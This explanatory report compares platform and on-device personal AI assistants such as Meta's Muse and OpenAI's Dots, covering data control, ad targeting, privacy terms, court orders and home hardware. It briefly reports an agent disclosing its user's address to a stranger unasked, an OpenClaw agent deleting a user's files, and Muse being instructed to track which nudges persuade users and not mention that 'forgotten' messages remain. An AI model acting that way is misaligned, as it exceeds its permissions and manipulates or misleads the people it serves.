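# Personal AI assistants without platform surveillance or consolidation: local control, economics and policy

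## The parts of a personal AI assistant and who controls each

A personal AI assistant is software, built on a language model, that answers one person's questions and uses their data and accounts to act for them. A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text and writes one token (roughly three quarters of an English word) at a time. Older voice assistants such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa mostly matched speech to a fixed set of commands. Current assistants can read a mailbox, open a web browser, fill in a form and keep working after the user closes the app.

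Two products now lead the field. Meta released Muse in the United States on September 8, 2026, and OpenAI followed on September 29 with Dots, a set of assistants inside ChatGPT (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*). Both are platform assistants, which run the model, store memory and carry out actions on servers the provider controls. A device assistant keeps its model and stored memory on hardware the user owns. A hybrid assistant does some of the work on the user's device and sends the rest to a cloud model.

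The question is whether ordinary people can have an assistant as useful as Dots or Muse without giving a few large companies their data and business. The answer depends largely on which part of the assistant we consider, since no single party controls all of them.

### Six parts

The model does the reading, planning and writing, and whoever holds its parameters (the billions of numbers that training produces) controls it. OpenAI launched Dots on its GPT-6 Astra model. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in November the company began to route tasks to models that need less computing power. OpenAI therefore chooses which model produces a given answer, and that choice can change from one week to the next. Muse runs on Muse Spark, which Meta keeps closed. *Life After Llama* explains that this broke with Meta's past practice, since its earlier Llama models were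 open-weight, meaning that anyone with enough hardware could download the parameters and run them. A company cannot withdraw or quietly alter a copy that someone else has already downloaded.

An assistant needs computers for two jobs. The first is inference, running a trained model to produce an answer, which takes fast chips and a lot of RAM. The second is providing a workspace with a browser, some files and the user's logins, which an ordinary PC can do. With Dots and Muse, the provider supplies both. Each dot has a browser that runs on OpenAI's computers (Xcelcor, *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you*, 2026). Muse runs on a virtual machine, a walled-off share of a server, in Meta's cloud, and the same machine stores the data and credentials for every service the user connects (Meta, *Introducing Muse*, 2026). Different computers can also do the two jobs. OpenClaw, an open-source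 agent that people install on their own computers, keeps the workspace there and can call a cloud model for inference.

Stored memory is the facts and past conversations that an assistant keeps about its user. A new dot starts with what ChatGPT already has in memory, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, and users cannot yet view or delete a dot's individual memories. Users can tell Muse to forget a particular thing. A device assistant keeps its memory in a file on the user's disk, which the user can open, copy or erase without anyone's permission.

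Connections let the assistant reach mail, calendars, shops and banks. Dots can use more than 4,000 apps through OpenAI's plugins and, with permission, can work directly on their owner's laptop. Muse users set access service by service, and can let Muse read their mail without letting it send any. The user and the provider share control over these connections, but websites can block any assistant, including one that runs on a home computer. Amazon has blocked Muse's shopping attempts because, it says, the agent failed to identify itself properly, and it is working to block agents from Google and OpenAI too, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). The restaurant-booking service Resy has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

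Apple and Google write the operating systems on nearly all phones, and they decide which apps may read notifications, send texts or keep running in the background. Some assistants already report phone notifications to their users (Parvez, 2026, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*). Neither OpenAI nor Meta owns a major phone operating system, so on a phone both work within limits that a rival sets. Running the assistant in the cloud partly avoids these limits, since a browser in a data centre needs no permission from Apple, but an assistant that runs on the phone itself remains subject to them.

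The last part is whoever pays for the assistant. Dots have been included in the $20-a-month ChatGPT Plus plan since December 2, 2026. Before that, they required the Pro plan, which starts at $100 a month. Muse has a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the free tier should be enough for the vast majority of users, though the technology site tbreak found that it requires a payment card. Muse carries no advertising. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said that Meta plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). Users of a device assistant pay for the hardware and electricity themselves.

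Meta has so far launched Muse only in the US, Canada and Mexico and says more markets will follow, according to tbreak. OpenAI limits Dots on personal accounts to paying subscribers aged 18 or over, but extends them to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

### One request, three assistants

Suppose a user types "move my dentist appointment and tell my sister". An online service hosts the user's calendar, the dental practice takes bookings through its website, and the sister will get an email. The table shows how the data moves through each kind of assistant.

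| Step | Platform assistant | Device assistant | Hybrid assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the request | The sentence goes to the provider, which can read it | The sentence stays on the device | The sentence stays on the device, where a small model sorts the work |
| Look up the appointment and the sister | The calendar entry, her address and the stored memory pass through the provider's servers; the provider can read all of it, and the calendar host its own part | The device reads its own copies; the calendar host can read the calendar | As with the device assistant |
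| Choose a new time | The provider's model receives the week's calendar | The local model works through the calendar; nothing leaves | The device sends a list of free hours without names; the cloud provider can read the hours |
| Change the booking | A browser on the provider's machine signs in; the provider and the practice can read the page | A browser on the device signs in; only the practice can read the page | As with the device assistant, unless the small model fails on the website and the device sends the page to the cloud |
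| Tell the sister | The provider's model writes and sends the email; the provider, the mail hosts and the sister can read it | The local model writes the email; the mail hosts and the sister can read it | As with the device assistant |
| Keep a record | The new date and the sister's name go into stored memory on the provider's servers | Both go into a file on the user's disk | Both go into a file on the user's disk |

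Encryption does not, on its own, take the provider out of the platform column. It protects the sentence on its way to the server, but ordinary inference needs the plain text once it arrives. Nor do approvals help with this. Muse checks with its user before it sends an email, and OpenAI says it designed dots to ask before a booking, which limits what the assistant can do. By then the provider's servers already hold the calendar. (Whether a company in fact looks is a matter of its policies and its staff, and so a different question from whether it could.)

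The practice, the calendar host and the mail hosts appear in every column. A device assistant removes one reader, the provider, which has the fullest view. The practice has the appointment and the mail hosts have the message to the sister, while the provider has both, along with the login and the rest of the week.

The hard part of building a hybrid assistant is deciding what is safe to send. *As We May Search* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and colleagues, 2026) is a study of software that searches a person's own files on their own laptop. The researchers doubt that anyone can separate private from harmless data with a simple rule. They give the example of a lawyer whose query to a public legal database reveals something about a confidential case. They propose that software work locally by default and ask for explicit consent before sending anything out. That seems workable for the dentist request,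 but an assistant that handles forty errands a day would have to ask very often, and Meta's executives told Axios that people who face too many requests start approving them by reflex.

Some leaks do not depend on where the model runs. TechSpot reports that Muse once told someone on Facebook Marketplace where its user lived and suggested that they come over, without asking the user first. A model on the user's own laptop could make the same mistake.

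### Local, private, open-weight, portable, loyal

People who want an alternative to Dots or Muse tend to ask for five things, often as if they were one. An assistant is local if its model and stored memory are on the user's own hardware. It is private if only the user and people the user chooses to share data with can read that data. It is open-weight if anyone can download its model. It is portable if the user can move their data, including stored memory, to another service in usable form. It is loyal if it puts the user's interests ahead of those of the company that made it.

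Products on the market can be local without being open-weight, or the reverse. Apple runs models on its phones and Google ships one called Gemini Nano inside the Chrome browser, as Zerhoudi and colleagues note. Both are local, but neither is open-weight. When Meta's chatbot ran on Llama, anyone could download the model, but whatever people typed into Meta's app still went to Meta.

Local software is not always private. In 2024 Microsoft previewed Recall, a Windows feature that takes regular screenshots so that users can search their past activity. Recall kept everything on the PC, but the security researcher Kevin Beaumont showed that other software on the same machine could copy its database. By contrast, Meta has announced a Muse Confidential VM that would run in Meta's cloud but, if it works as Meta describes, would still be private because only the user would hold the encryption key.

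Portability can differ between kinds of data, even at one provider. ChatGPT lets users download their past conversations, which makes those conversations somewhat portable, though OpenAI keeps its own readable copy. OpenAI's dots offer no comparable view of their individual memories.

Loyalty is the property that technical protections do least to secure. Meta plans to take a cut of transactions, so it could earn more when Muse sends its user to one shop instead of another, even if it could not read a single message in the Confidential VM. Nothing shows that Muse steers people in this way, but encryption would not remove the incentive. The first demand in *The Personal AI Manifesto*, by Damien Henry, a developer who campaigns for user-owned AI, is for an AI free of any conflict of interest, "present or future".

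Local-first software, an older idea from software design, combines several of these wishes. *Local-first software* (2019), an essay by Martin Kleppmann and three co-authors, is about documents and notes and predates assistants of this kind. It proposes that the primary copy of the data stay on the user's own device, while servers hold secondary copies for backup, sharing and moving between devices. The essay lists seven ideals: software should respond at once, work across devices, work offline, allow collaboration, keep data usable for decades, protect privacy by default, and leave ownership and control with the user. Zerhoudi and colleagues condense this to the principle that a network should improve the software but the software should never depend on it.

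The definition fits some parts of an assistant better than others. Stored memory, mail and calendar copies can be local-first today, since they are ordinary files. The model is harder to make local-first. An assistant that keeps all its memory at home but calls a cloud model for every answer meets the ideal of ownership but can't work offline. Henry's compromise is a system that fits on a portable drive, with all the user's data in readable form and local models as a failsafe for the most important tasks.

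### The case that it cannot be done

The argument against all this is common in pieces, but its proponents rarely set it out whole. What follows is a reconstruction.

1. Useful assistants need models too big for the devices people have at home.
2. Data centres run any given model more cheaply than a home device can.
3. Hosting gathers in a few firms.
4. Those hosts can read their users' data and have reason to.
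5. Ordinary people cannot run the alternatives safely.
6. Law and public money will not change any of this.

Therefore ordinary people cannot have an assistant as useful as Dots or Muse without giving a few large companies their data and their custom.

The premises matter in different ways, so disproving one may give people only half of what they want, or give it only to those willing to pay more. If hosts could not read the data they process, people's data would stay private, but the same few companies would keep their customers. If hosting spread to hundreds of small firms, customers would spread out too, but each firm could still read the data it processed. If home devices could run good enough models, many people might still choose the cloud because it cost less.

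Some of the best-known supporters of this argument dislike its conclusion. Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging app Signal, warned the South by Southwest festival in March 2025 that an assistant's model powerful enough to run someone's errands would almost certainly not run on their device, and that their data would go to a cloud server for processing. The most direct reply comes from Zerhoudi and colleagues, who tested a narrower task. On a laptop with 16 GB of RAM, a local model with 7 billion parameters came within four points of a cloud model at answering questions from a collection of 10,000 passages. The cloud model, GPT-4o mini, is small and now old, and answering questions from passages is very different from running errands such as rebooking a dentist appointment. The researchers also concede that local systems cannot match cloud-scale reasoning. The developers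 of OpenJarvis, an open-source framework for assistants on personal devices, make a broader claim for local models.

Adam Fry, who heads ChatGPT's consumer business, called the abilities of Dots "compute-heavy" in November and said that a mass release would need a breakthrough in efficiency. A month later, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6.2 Sol model handled harder everyday tasks at about one-seventh the cost of GPT-6 Astra. Forlini treats this as the reason Dots could move to the $20 plan. If the makers of open-weight models can reproduce such gains, assistants that run at home could benefit too, because completing the same errand with fewer tokens saves work on any machine.

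Zuckerberg predicts that billions of people will have a personal agent within five years, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in September to expect a product for billions "someday". Each is building as though his company will be one of the firms serving those billions, though neither has to believe that only a few firms can. Henry instead wants open standards and a market in which many developers offer agents that process personal data in secure settings. A startup called Instinct already competes with Muse and Dots, so new firms can at least enter the market.

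The security writer Bruce Schneier defends the premise about reading data in *AI and Trust* (2023). He argues that people will treat assistants as friends when they are services, and that the companies behind them will use that trust to serve themselves. Meta denies that this applies to Muse. It says that it does not share users' conversations with its advertising systems, and it presents the Confidential VM as a way to block even its own access.

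People who doubt that ordinary users can manage alone can point to Summer Yue, who works at Meta. She described on X how an OpenClaw agent deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email. If that can happen to someone at an AI company, it can presumably happen to anyone. But one widely shared mishap doesn't show how often this happens, and Muse's own mistake with the home address shows that professional hosting is no guarantee. Zerhoudi and colleagues are more hopeful. They say that millions of people already run models on their own machines every day, and cite 52 million monthly downloads of Ollama, a program for doing so. However, the number of downloads is not the number of users, and people who install Ollama are probably not typical of WhatsApp users.

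The premise about law and public money is a forecast, and it has the fewest committed defenders. Schneier rejects it outright. He wants governments to fund public AI models and to place legal duties of trust on companies that handle personal data. Henry doesn't seem to be waiting for either. His plan for 2026 is to build tools himself, including software to export a person's messages and contacts from the big platforms, by scraping if there is no official way to do it.

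## What assistant providers learn about users and how they use it

Critics of company-hosted assistants assume that the companies can read their users' data and have reason to. The companies can read it because ordinary inference needs unencrypted text. Whether a company has reason to depends on what it does with the text after answering the user. Critics tend to call this surveillance and the companies tend to deny it, partly because they define the word differently.

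### What counts as surveillance

Surveillance here means that an assistant's provider collects a person's data, retains it, and uses it for purposes the person did not choose. All three conditions must hold. An assistant that moves a dentist appointment sends the week's calendar to its provider, but this is not surveillance if the provider uses the calendar only for that task. A data breach is a security failure rather than surveillance, because an outsider takes data that the provider meant to protect. Retention makes both problems worse, since a provider that deleted data immediately after use would have none to analyze for other purposes and little that an outsider could steal.

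It makes sense to say that a user chooses a use of their data only by asking for it or switching it on. If leaving a default setting alone also counted, users would have chosen nearly everything in a company's terms, which few of them read.

Ads based only on the current conversation are harder to classify. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about tents and sees a tent ad under the answer. The user did not choose the advertising, but if the ad system uses no earlier record and keeps none afterward, it works much like a camping magazine that prints tent ads, and the definition does not cover it. The definition does apply once the provider keeps a record of which ads the person saw, clicked and bought from.

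A provider might also keep a user's stored memory for years and never open it except to answer that user. This is not surveillance either, but it leaves the user exposed, because the provider can change its policy, receive a subpoena or be bought by another company. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) reserves the right to transfer personal data to a successor in a merger or bankruptcy. Someone who wants to be the only person able to read their assistant's memory will object to this storage whether or not anyone else reads it.

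Scanning for abuse, by contrast, meets the definition, because most users never asked for it, even if many would agree to it. OpenAI says it monitors content on its platforms to prevent fraud, illegal activity and misuse, and that it may keep the data of accounts it bans. Meeting the definition does not make a practice wrong, and abuse scanning may be justified, because a provider that never looked could not stop someone from using its assistant to defraud pensioners. Limiting the definition to commercial purposes would exclude abuse scanning, but it would also exclude searching chats on behalf of a government, which seems worse.

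### What the terms allow

*User Privacy and Large Language Models*, a Stanford study by King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), compares the terms for chatbots from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by one estimate hold nearly 90% of the US market. The team started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed its links, and opened new accounts to collect any terms shown during sign-up. This produced 28 documents, six of them from OpenAI. The team coded the documents by hand, using a scheme based mainly on California's consumer privacy law, and a second member checked each coder's work.

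They concluded that all six companies appear to train their models on users' chats by default. Anthropic had been the exception, asking users to opt in, until it announced in August 2025 that they would have to opt out. The companies generally exclude paying business customers' chats from training by default, while ordinary users must find a setting to opt out.

The evidence that providers train on chats is stronger for some companies than for others. Amazon's written policies did not mention the practice, so the researchers relied on a notice inside its Nova chatbot that interactions "may be reviewed and retained" to improve services, including AI models. Several other policies also use the word "may", which King and colleagues take to mean that the company does train on chats unless it explicitly denies it. That is a reasonable reading of a legal document, but companies also reserve rights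 they never use, so the study shows only what they allow themselves to do.

The researchers found that every company appears to keep some chats indefinitely, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks. They classified Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping chats in general for an indefinite period. Google kept chats for 18 months by default, or three years if human reviewers had read them. Anthropic kept chats for 30 days if the user had opted out of training and for five years otherwise.

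Their finding on children is the least certain. Four of the six companies appeared to include children's chats in training. Google, one of the four, said it would train on the chats of 13- to 18-year-olds only if they opted in. The other three, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, did not say how they handled teenagers' chats, so the researchers inferred that they treated them like anyone else's. The paper is also inconsistent about whether Amazon lets teenagers open accounts. Microsoft said it excluded users under 18 from training, and Anthropic did not accept them.

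A chat can reveal more than a form or a search query because people explain themselves. King and colleagues give the example of someone who mentions being HIV-positive and then says how they caught it. Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training. Contractors who reviewed chats for Meta told journalists that they routinely saw information that identified people.

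OpenAI and Meta have both changed their terms since that study. In its policy of May 18, 2026, OpenAI still says it may train on what users provide, including data from connected services such as a mailbox, unless they opt out. It says it removes deleted chats within 30 days, except for material it keeps for security or legal duties or has already separated from the user's account for training. toolongdidntread's *Privacy Policy* (2026), which tracks changes to such documents, shows a further revision on September 2.

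King's team could find no clear way to keep chats with Meta's older chatbot, Meta AI, out of training. Fried (2026) reports in *Meta's new motto* that the newer Muse lets users turn training off, although it is on by default. But Meta has also begun to use chats with Meta AI for advertising.

### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

OpenAI started testing ads in the United States on February 9, 2026. Suppose someone there asks ChatGPT which tent to take to Scotland in October.

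The system first has to determine whether a user can see ads. Only people on the Free and Go plans can, according to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*. OpenAI excludes accounts that belong to people under 18, which it identifies using their stated age and a model that estimates age from behaviour such as the topics they discuss and when they use ChatGPT. It shows no ads in Temporary Chats or next to conversations about health or politics.

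The system then looks for suitable ads by comparing the subject and apparent purpose of the conversation with each ad's title, text and landing page, and with the advertiser's hints about where the ad should appear. It also takes account of the user's general location and language. If personalisation is on, it can draw on past chats, stored memory and the ads the user has clicked or hidden. Someone who told ChatGPT about a new baby in June might therefore see an ad for a family tent, though they mentioned only the weather in this conversation.

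If several ads qualify, the system ranks them by factors including relevance and each advertiser's bid. The top-ranked ad appears below the answer with a label. OpenAI says that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and do not influence its answers. By default the model has no access to the ad, but the user can share it with the model and ask about it.

Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of views and clicks. OpenAI says advertisers never get chats, memories, names, email addresses, IP addresses or precise locations. If a user messages an advertiser through an ad, the advertiser sees only those messages. This limits what leaves the company, but an advertiser that asks to appear in conversations about unpaid debts can still guess what a visitor from that ad had been discussing, and it learns the visitor's name if they fill in a form.

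More information flows the other way, from advertisers to OpenAI. OpenAI says it may receive data from advertisers, including what people bought from them, to measure and improve the ads. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) names two tools for this, Pixel and Conversions API. On other advertising platforms, a pixel is code on a shop's website that reports what a visitor does there, and a conversions API lets the shop's server send similar reports. OpenAI also offers custom audiences, which on other platforms let advertisers target lists of people they already know. Most campaigns are now either charged by the click or set to let the system aim for an outcome such as a sale. The system can only learn to aim for sales if it receives data on which ads led to them.

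A user who turns off personalisation will see as many ads as before. OpenAI says it will choose them based on the current conversation and will no longer use other chats, ad history or the topics it has linked to the user. A separate switch controls only the use of past chats and memory. Users can also delete their ads data, which OpenAI removes from its servers within 30 days. To avoid ads, a user has to pay for Plus or accept a version of the Free plan with fewer messages and without tools such as image generation.

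With personalisation off, OpenAI chooses ads much as a camping magazine does, by subject. With it on, OpenAI keeps a record of past conversations and uses it to sell advertising, which meets the definition of surveillance for anyone who never chose personalisation. OpenAI did not at first offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area and Switzerland.

### Less than a dollar a head

On August 31, 2026, OpenAI announced that ads had reached an annualised revenue run rate of $1 billion and that ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users. That is a little under $1 per user per year. A run rate projects recent revenue over twelve months, so OpenAI had not yet taken in $1 billion from ads. The user count includes subscribers, who see no ads, and people in countries where OpenAI does not yet sell ads, so revenue per user who can see ads is higher. If only a third of users could see ads,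 it would be about $3 a year, compared with the $240 a year that a Plus subscriber pays.

Meta earned about $160 billion from advertising in 2024, or roughly $48 for each of the approximately 3.3 billion people who used its apps daily.

OpenAI seems likely to face pressure to close this gap, although its figure could also be read as reassuring, since a company that makes so little from each person's attention has little to lose by leaving their history alone. It can sell ads in more countries or show more of them, and neither requires it to know more about anyone. It can also charge more per ad, and advertisers generally pay more when they can pick their audience and check who bought something. OpenAI says it plans more ad formats, more ways to measure results and "more native ways" for businesses to deal with consumers inside ChatGPT.

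Better targeting does not necessarily require longer memory, however. Search engines have made a great deal of money from ads based on what someone has just typed, and a person who tells ChatGPT about their budget, trip and bad back has already provided most of what an advertiser wants to know. Figures for Europe, if OpenAI published them, would help show how much the rest of a user's history adds. Without them, it is hard to say whether OpenAI needs that history to target ads well.

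### Chats with Meta AI

Meta uses conversations differently, because it can act on them in its other apps. On December 16, 2025, it began using chats with Meta AI to decide which ads and recommendations people see in their feeds, as Roytburg (2025) reported when Meta announced the change. The change covers the chatbot in Facebook, Instagram and Messenger and in the Ray-Ban Display glasses. In PolitiFact's example, someone who talks to the chatbot about hiking then sees hiking groups or ads for boots. Meta says it designed the system to avoid basing ads on conversations about religious views, sexual orientation, or racial or ethnic origin. It also says it does not train its AI on people's private messages to one another.

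*Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) found that Facebook's new privacy policy covers prompts, responses, requested actions and feedback. It also covers what other people tell the chatbot about a user, including messages and content the user sent them. Someone who has never opened Meta AI can therefore appear in its records if a friend pastes in their message and asks how to reply.

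This fully meets the definition of surveillance, because the company keeps a person's conversation from one place and uses it to sell advertising in another. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025), a US campaign group, and the Center for Digital Democracy asked the Federal Trade Commission to intervene. They argued that the agency's 2020 order against Facebook requires Meta to assess the privacy risks of every new or changed product that uses consumer data, and to document safeguards against them.

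### What Meta and OpenAI promise for Muse and Dots

Muse carries no ads, and neither do Dots, which OpenAI offers only on ad-free plans. This weakens the claim that their makers have an advertising motive to read what passes through them. But an assistant that runs errands collects far more information than a chatbot does, and the companies have other uses for what they learn.

Meta's uses are better documented because it lets users open the files containing Muse's instructions and notes. Harry Booth analysed those instructions for TIME in *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026). Every hour, Muse updates pages on its user and on the people who appear in the user's chats, messages and emails. The pages record how they met, what they have argued about, and the "tensions and alliances" among them. Meta instructs Muse to infer goals that users have not stated and to note which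 kinds of prompt work on them. One example in the instructions describes a user who responds better to short nudges after 10 p.m. Meta did not dispute the findings, but replied that Muse remembers what matters to people, including what they choose to share about others, so that it can be helpful.

A good assistant needs much of this information. A human secretary would also know that two cousins aren't speaking and would seat them apart, and a user who asks Muse to plan a dinner has in effect asked it to know such things. But the notes also cover people who made no such request. A sister who gets an email about a dentist appointment may find that Muse keeps a page on her, although she has never used it and has no setting to change.

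Some of what Muse learns also goes to Meta. Muse agents have instructions to share lessons, such as when nudges are most persuasive, after removing names and other identifying details. Meta told TIME that it uses these lessons to improve the product as a whole and does not pass them directly from one user's machine to another's. Removing identifying details protects individuals reasonably well if Muse does it properly, but the purpose is still to make Muse more persuasive to everyone, and Meta plans to earn its money from the purchases Muse makes.

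| | Muse | Dots |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | None; Meta says conversations and the data on the user's machine stay out of its ad systems | None on any plan that includes Dots |
| Training | On by default, with a switch to turn it off | OpenAI may train on what users of personal plans provide, unless they opt out |
| What the user can inspect | Muse's working files and notes, which the user can also export | Individual memories not yet visible |
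| Deletion | Users can tell Muse to forget something, but the original message may stay in the chat | Individual memories not yet deletable; deleted ChatGPT chats go within 30 days, with exceptions |
| Another company involved | Stripe's Link can handle payments with a one-time card | Linq carries text messages to and from a dot |

The row on deletion omits an instruction TIME found, in which Meta tells Muse not to mention that a user's original messages may remain visible after a request to forget. Users can still scroll up to see the messages, so Meta isn't concealing the data itself, but it seems to prefer that users not think about the difference between forgetting and deleting.

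OpenAI has so far shown less of how its assistant works. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a protected workspace for each dot, rules that users can set, and a separate check before a dot acts. These measures control what a dot does and guard against break-ins, but they do not limit what OpenAI can read. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) disclose that texts to and from a dot pass through Linq, an outside messaging firm whose systems OpenAI says it has tested for weaknesses.

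Meta had not yet released the encrypted Confidential VM, its largest promise, when TIME published its analysis on October 6. Fried adds that some of Muse's protections do not cover people who use Meta AI through Facebook or Instagram, so the same question can fall under different rules depending on which Meta app a person uses.

The number of data types an app collects, which the press often reports, is a poor guide to what its provider learns about users or how it uses that information. *Meta Muse Ranks Second in AI App Data Collection Comparison* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that Muse lists 31 types in its privacy disclosures, the second most among the AI apps that the security firm Surfshark compared. An app that reads mail, pays bills and books travel will have a long list whatever its maker intends. Muse has also reached the UK, where data regulators are watching it closely, according to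 TechRadar's *‘Privacy must be built into consumer-facing agentic products’*.

### The providers' reply

OpenAI defends advertising by saying that keeping the Free and Go plans fast and reliable takes a lot of expensive infrastructure, and that ads help keep ChatGPT open to people who don't subscribe. The argument has some force, because hundreds of millions of people could not or would not pay $240 a year, and for many of them an ad for a tent is a minor drawback. OpenAI also says that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, which would avoid a common complaint about social media.

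Ads bring in less than a dollar per person, however, so they cannot yet pay for much of that access. Muse also shows that a company can offer a free assistant without ads, at least for now. But it is an imperfect counterexample, because Meta's other advertising brings in enough money to fund Muse until transaction fees arrive, if they do, whereas OpenAI has no such business.

Both companies also point to the controls they give users, which are better than the ones King's team found in 2025. A person who spends ten minutes in the settings can keep their chats out of training and their history out of ad selection. OpenAI says it also works to remove personal identifiers from training sets wherever possible and trains its models to refuse requests for private information about real people.

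The default settings are the weak point, because companies know that most people leave them unchanged, and both OpenAI and Meta have set training to "on". If users wanted to contribute their chats, the companies could ask and would lose little. They don't ask, which suggests they expect many people to say no.

### Courts and governments

A judge can override a provider's promises about user data. OpenAI says it may share personal data with authorities to comply with the law, or if it decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms. It may also keep data past its normal limits if it receives a lawful subpoena.

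The largest test so far came from a copyright case that the New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI in federal court in New York. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT's output logs, including logs of chats that users had deleted or would delete. The order covered consumer accounts but not OpenAI's Enterprise and Edu customers. One user tried to intervene, arguing that the order amounted to a mass surveillance programme, but Wang denied the request and rejected that description. On the definition used above she was right, since OpenAI held the extra logs without using them for anything else, but for about four months pressing "delete" did not erase a covered user's chats. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on September 26, 2025.

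In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. OpenAI had wanted to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026, finding that removing identifying details and the court's limits on who could see the chats protected users well enough. The users who wrote the chats were not parties to the case, and most will never know whether their chats were in the sample.

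Privilege, which lets people keep certain communications out of court, protects conversations with AI assistants only in some cases. In *United States v. Heppner*, a fraud case in New York, the defendant had used Anthropic's Claude to work through his defence. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could use the resulting documents. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that no lawyer had told Heppner to use it. He also reasoned that Heppner could not expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect his inputs, train on them and disclose them to the authorities. The same month, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan protected the ChatGPT material of a woman representing herself in a civil suit. He treated ChatGPT as a tool and held that using it did not disclose her preparations to her opponent. The cases differ in several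 respects, and two trial-court rulings do not settle the law.

An assistant running on Heppner's own device would have removed only one of Rakoff's reasons, the one based on the provider's privacy policy. It would not have kept the documents from the government, since FBI agents seized them in a search of his home. But storing chats on users' devices does reduce how many people a single order can reach. A court can order one company to preserve the chats of everyone who uses its service, but if the chats are on users' own computers, someone has to name each user and retrieve the chats from that user's computer.

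## Whether a model on a user's own device is good enough

Keeping chats on the user's own computer protects people only if a model there can do the work. The first premise of the case against on-device assistants is that useful assistants need models too big for the devices people have at home. Whether that is true depends on the device, the task and, to a surprising degree, the software around the model.

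### What fits in RAM

A device normally has to hold all of a model's parameters in RAM to run the model at a comfortable speed. The number of bytes needed is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by 8. A model with 14 billion parameters at 16 bits each needs 28 GB, which is more than most laptops have. Quantisation stores the parameters with fewer bits, and at 4 bits the same model needs about 7 GB. The operating system, other apps and the text the model is working on also need memory, so only part of a 16 GB laptop's RAM is available for the parameters.

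Quantisation reduces accuracy somewhat because it stores each of a model's numbers less precisely. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan et al., 2025) measured the loss on eight open-weight models at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Accuracy fell by about 2.5 percentage points at each step down, while going from 16 bits to 4 cut energy use by a factor of 3 to 3.5. Qwen3-14B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 54.5% on graduate-level questions at 16 bits and 49.0% at 4 bits. The smaller Qwen3-4B scored 48.5% at 16 bits, where it takes up 8 GB. The paper recommends choosing the larger model with fewer bits, but here the larger model's advantage was half a percentage point.

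A model's speed depends on how fast the chip can read RAM, because the chip must read every parameter the model uses to generate each token. The M4 Max chip in Apple's desktops reads 546 GB a second, so it could generate at most 78 tokens a second with a 7 GB model. An iPhone 16 Pro reads about 60 GB a second and could generate eight or nine, if the model fit in its RAM. Many newer models are faster because they use only some of their parameters for each token. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B has 120 billion parameters but uses fewer than 20 billion for each token, so it runs about as fast as a much smaller model, though it still needs about 60 GB of RAM.

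Phones have the least memory. The iPhone 16 Pro has 8 GB, and when Saad-Falcon's team ran Qwen3-4B on it at 4-bit precision, the model got 38.0% of questions right and took 37 seconds per question. On an M4 Max desktop, it got 44.5% right and took 3.5 seconds per question.

Most consumer laptops have 8 or 16 GB of RAM, and higher-end gaming laptops have 32 GB, according to *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here* (Ackerman, 2026). Graphics cards have their own RAM. *Local LLM Hardware Guide 2026* (Ganglani, 2026) says that 8 GB on the card is enough for a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 24 GB for one with 32 billion at 4 bits, while one with 70 billion needs 48 GB or more. Several companies now sell machines with 128 GB for running models at home, and the new laptops of this kind cost up to $6,000, according to Ackerman.

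In *Personal AI, On Personal Devices*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2026) tested seven machines and listed their April 2026 prices. The times below are calculated from the speeds they measured on a long request, in which the model reads about 24,000 words and writes 3,000.

| Machine | RAM | Price | Model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mac Mini M4 | 24 GB | $999 | Qwen3.5-9B | 8½ minutes |
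| Radeon RX 9070 XT graphics card | 16 GB | $599, without the PC | Qwen3.5-9B | 1½ minutes |
| Intel Arc Pro B70 graphics card | 32 GB | $949, without the PC | Qwen3.5-27B | 4 minutes |
| Ryzen AI Max desktop | 128 GB | $1,999 | Nemotron-Super-120B | 4 minutes |
| Mac Studio M4 Max | 128 GB | $3,499 | Qwen3.5-122B | 1½ minutes |
| Nvidia DGX Spark | 128 GB | $4,699 | Qwen3.5-122B | 3½ minutes |

The Mac Mini spent 90 seconds processing its input before producing any output. This delay matters for an assistant because every web page it opens adds text for the model to process.

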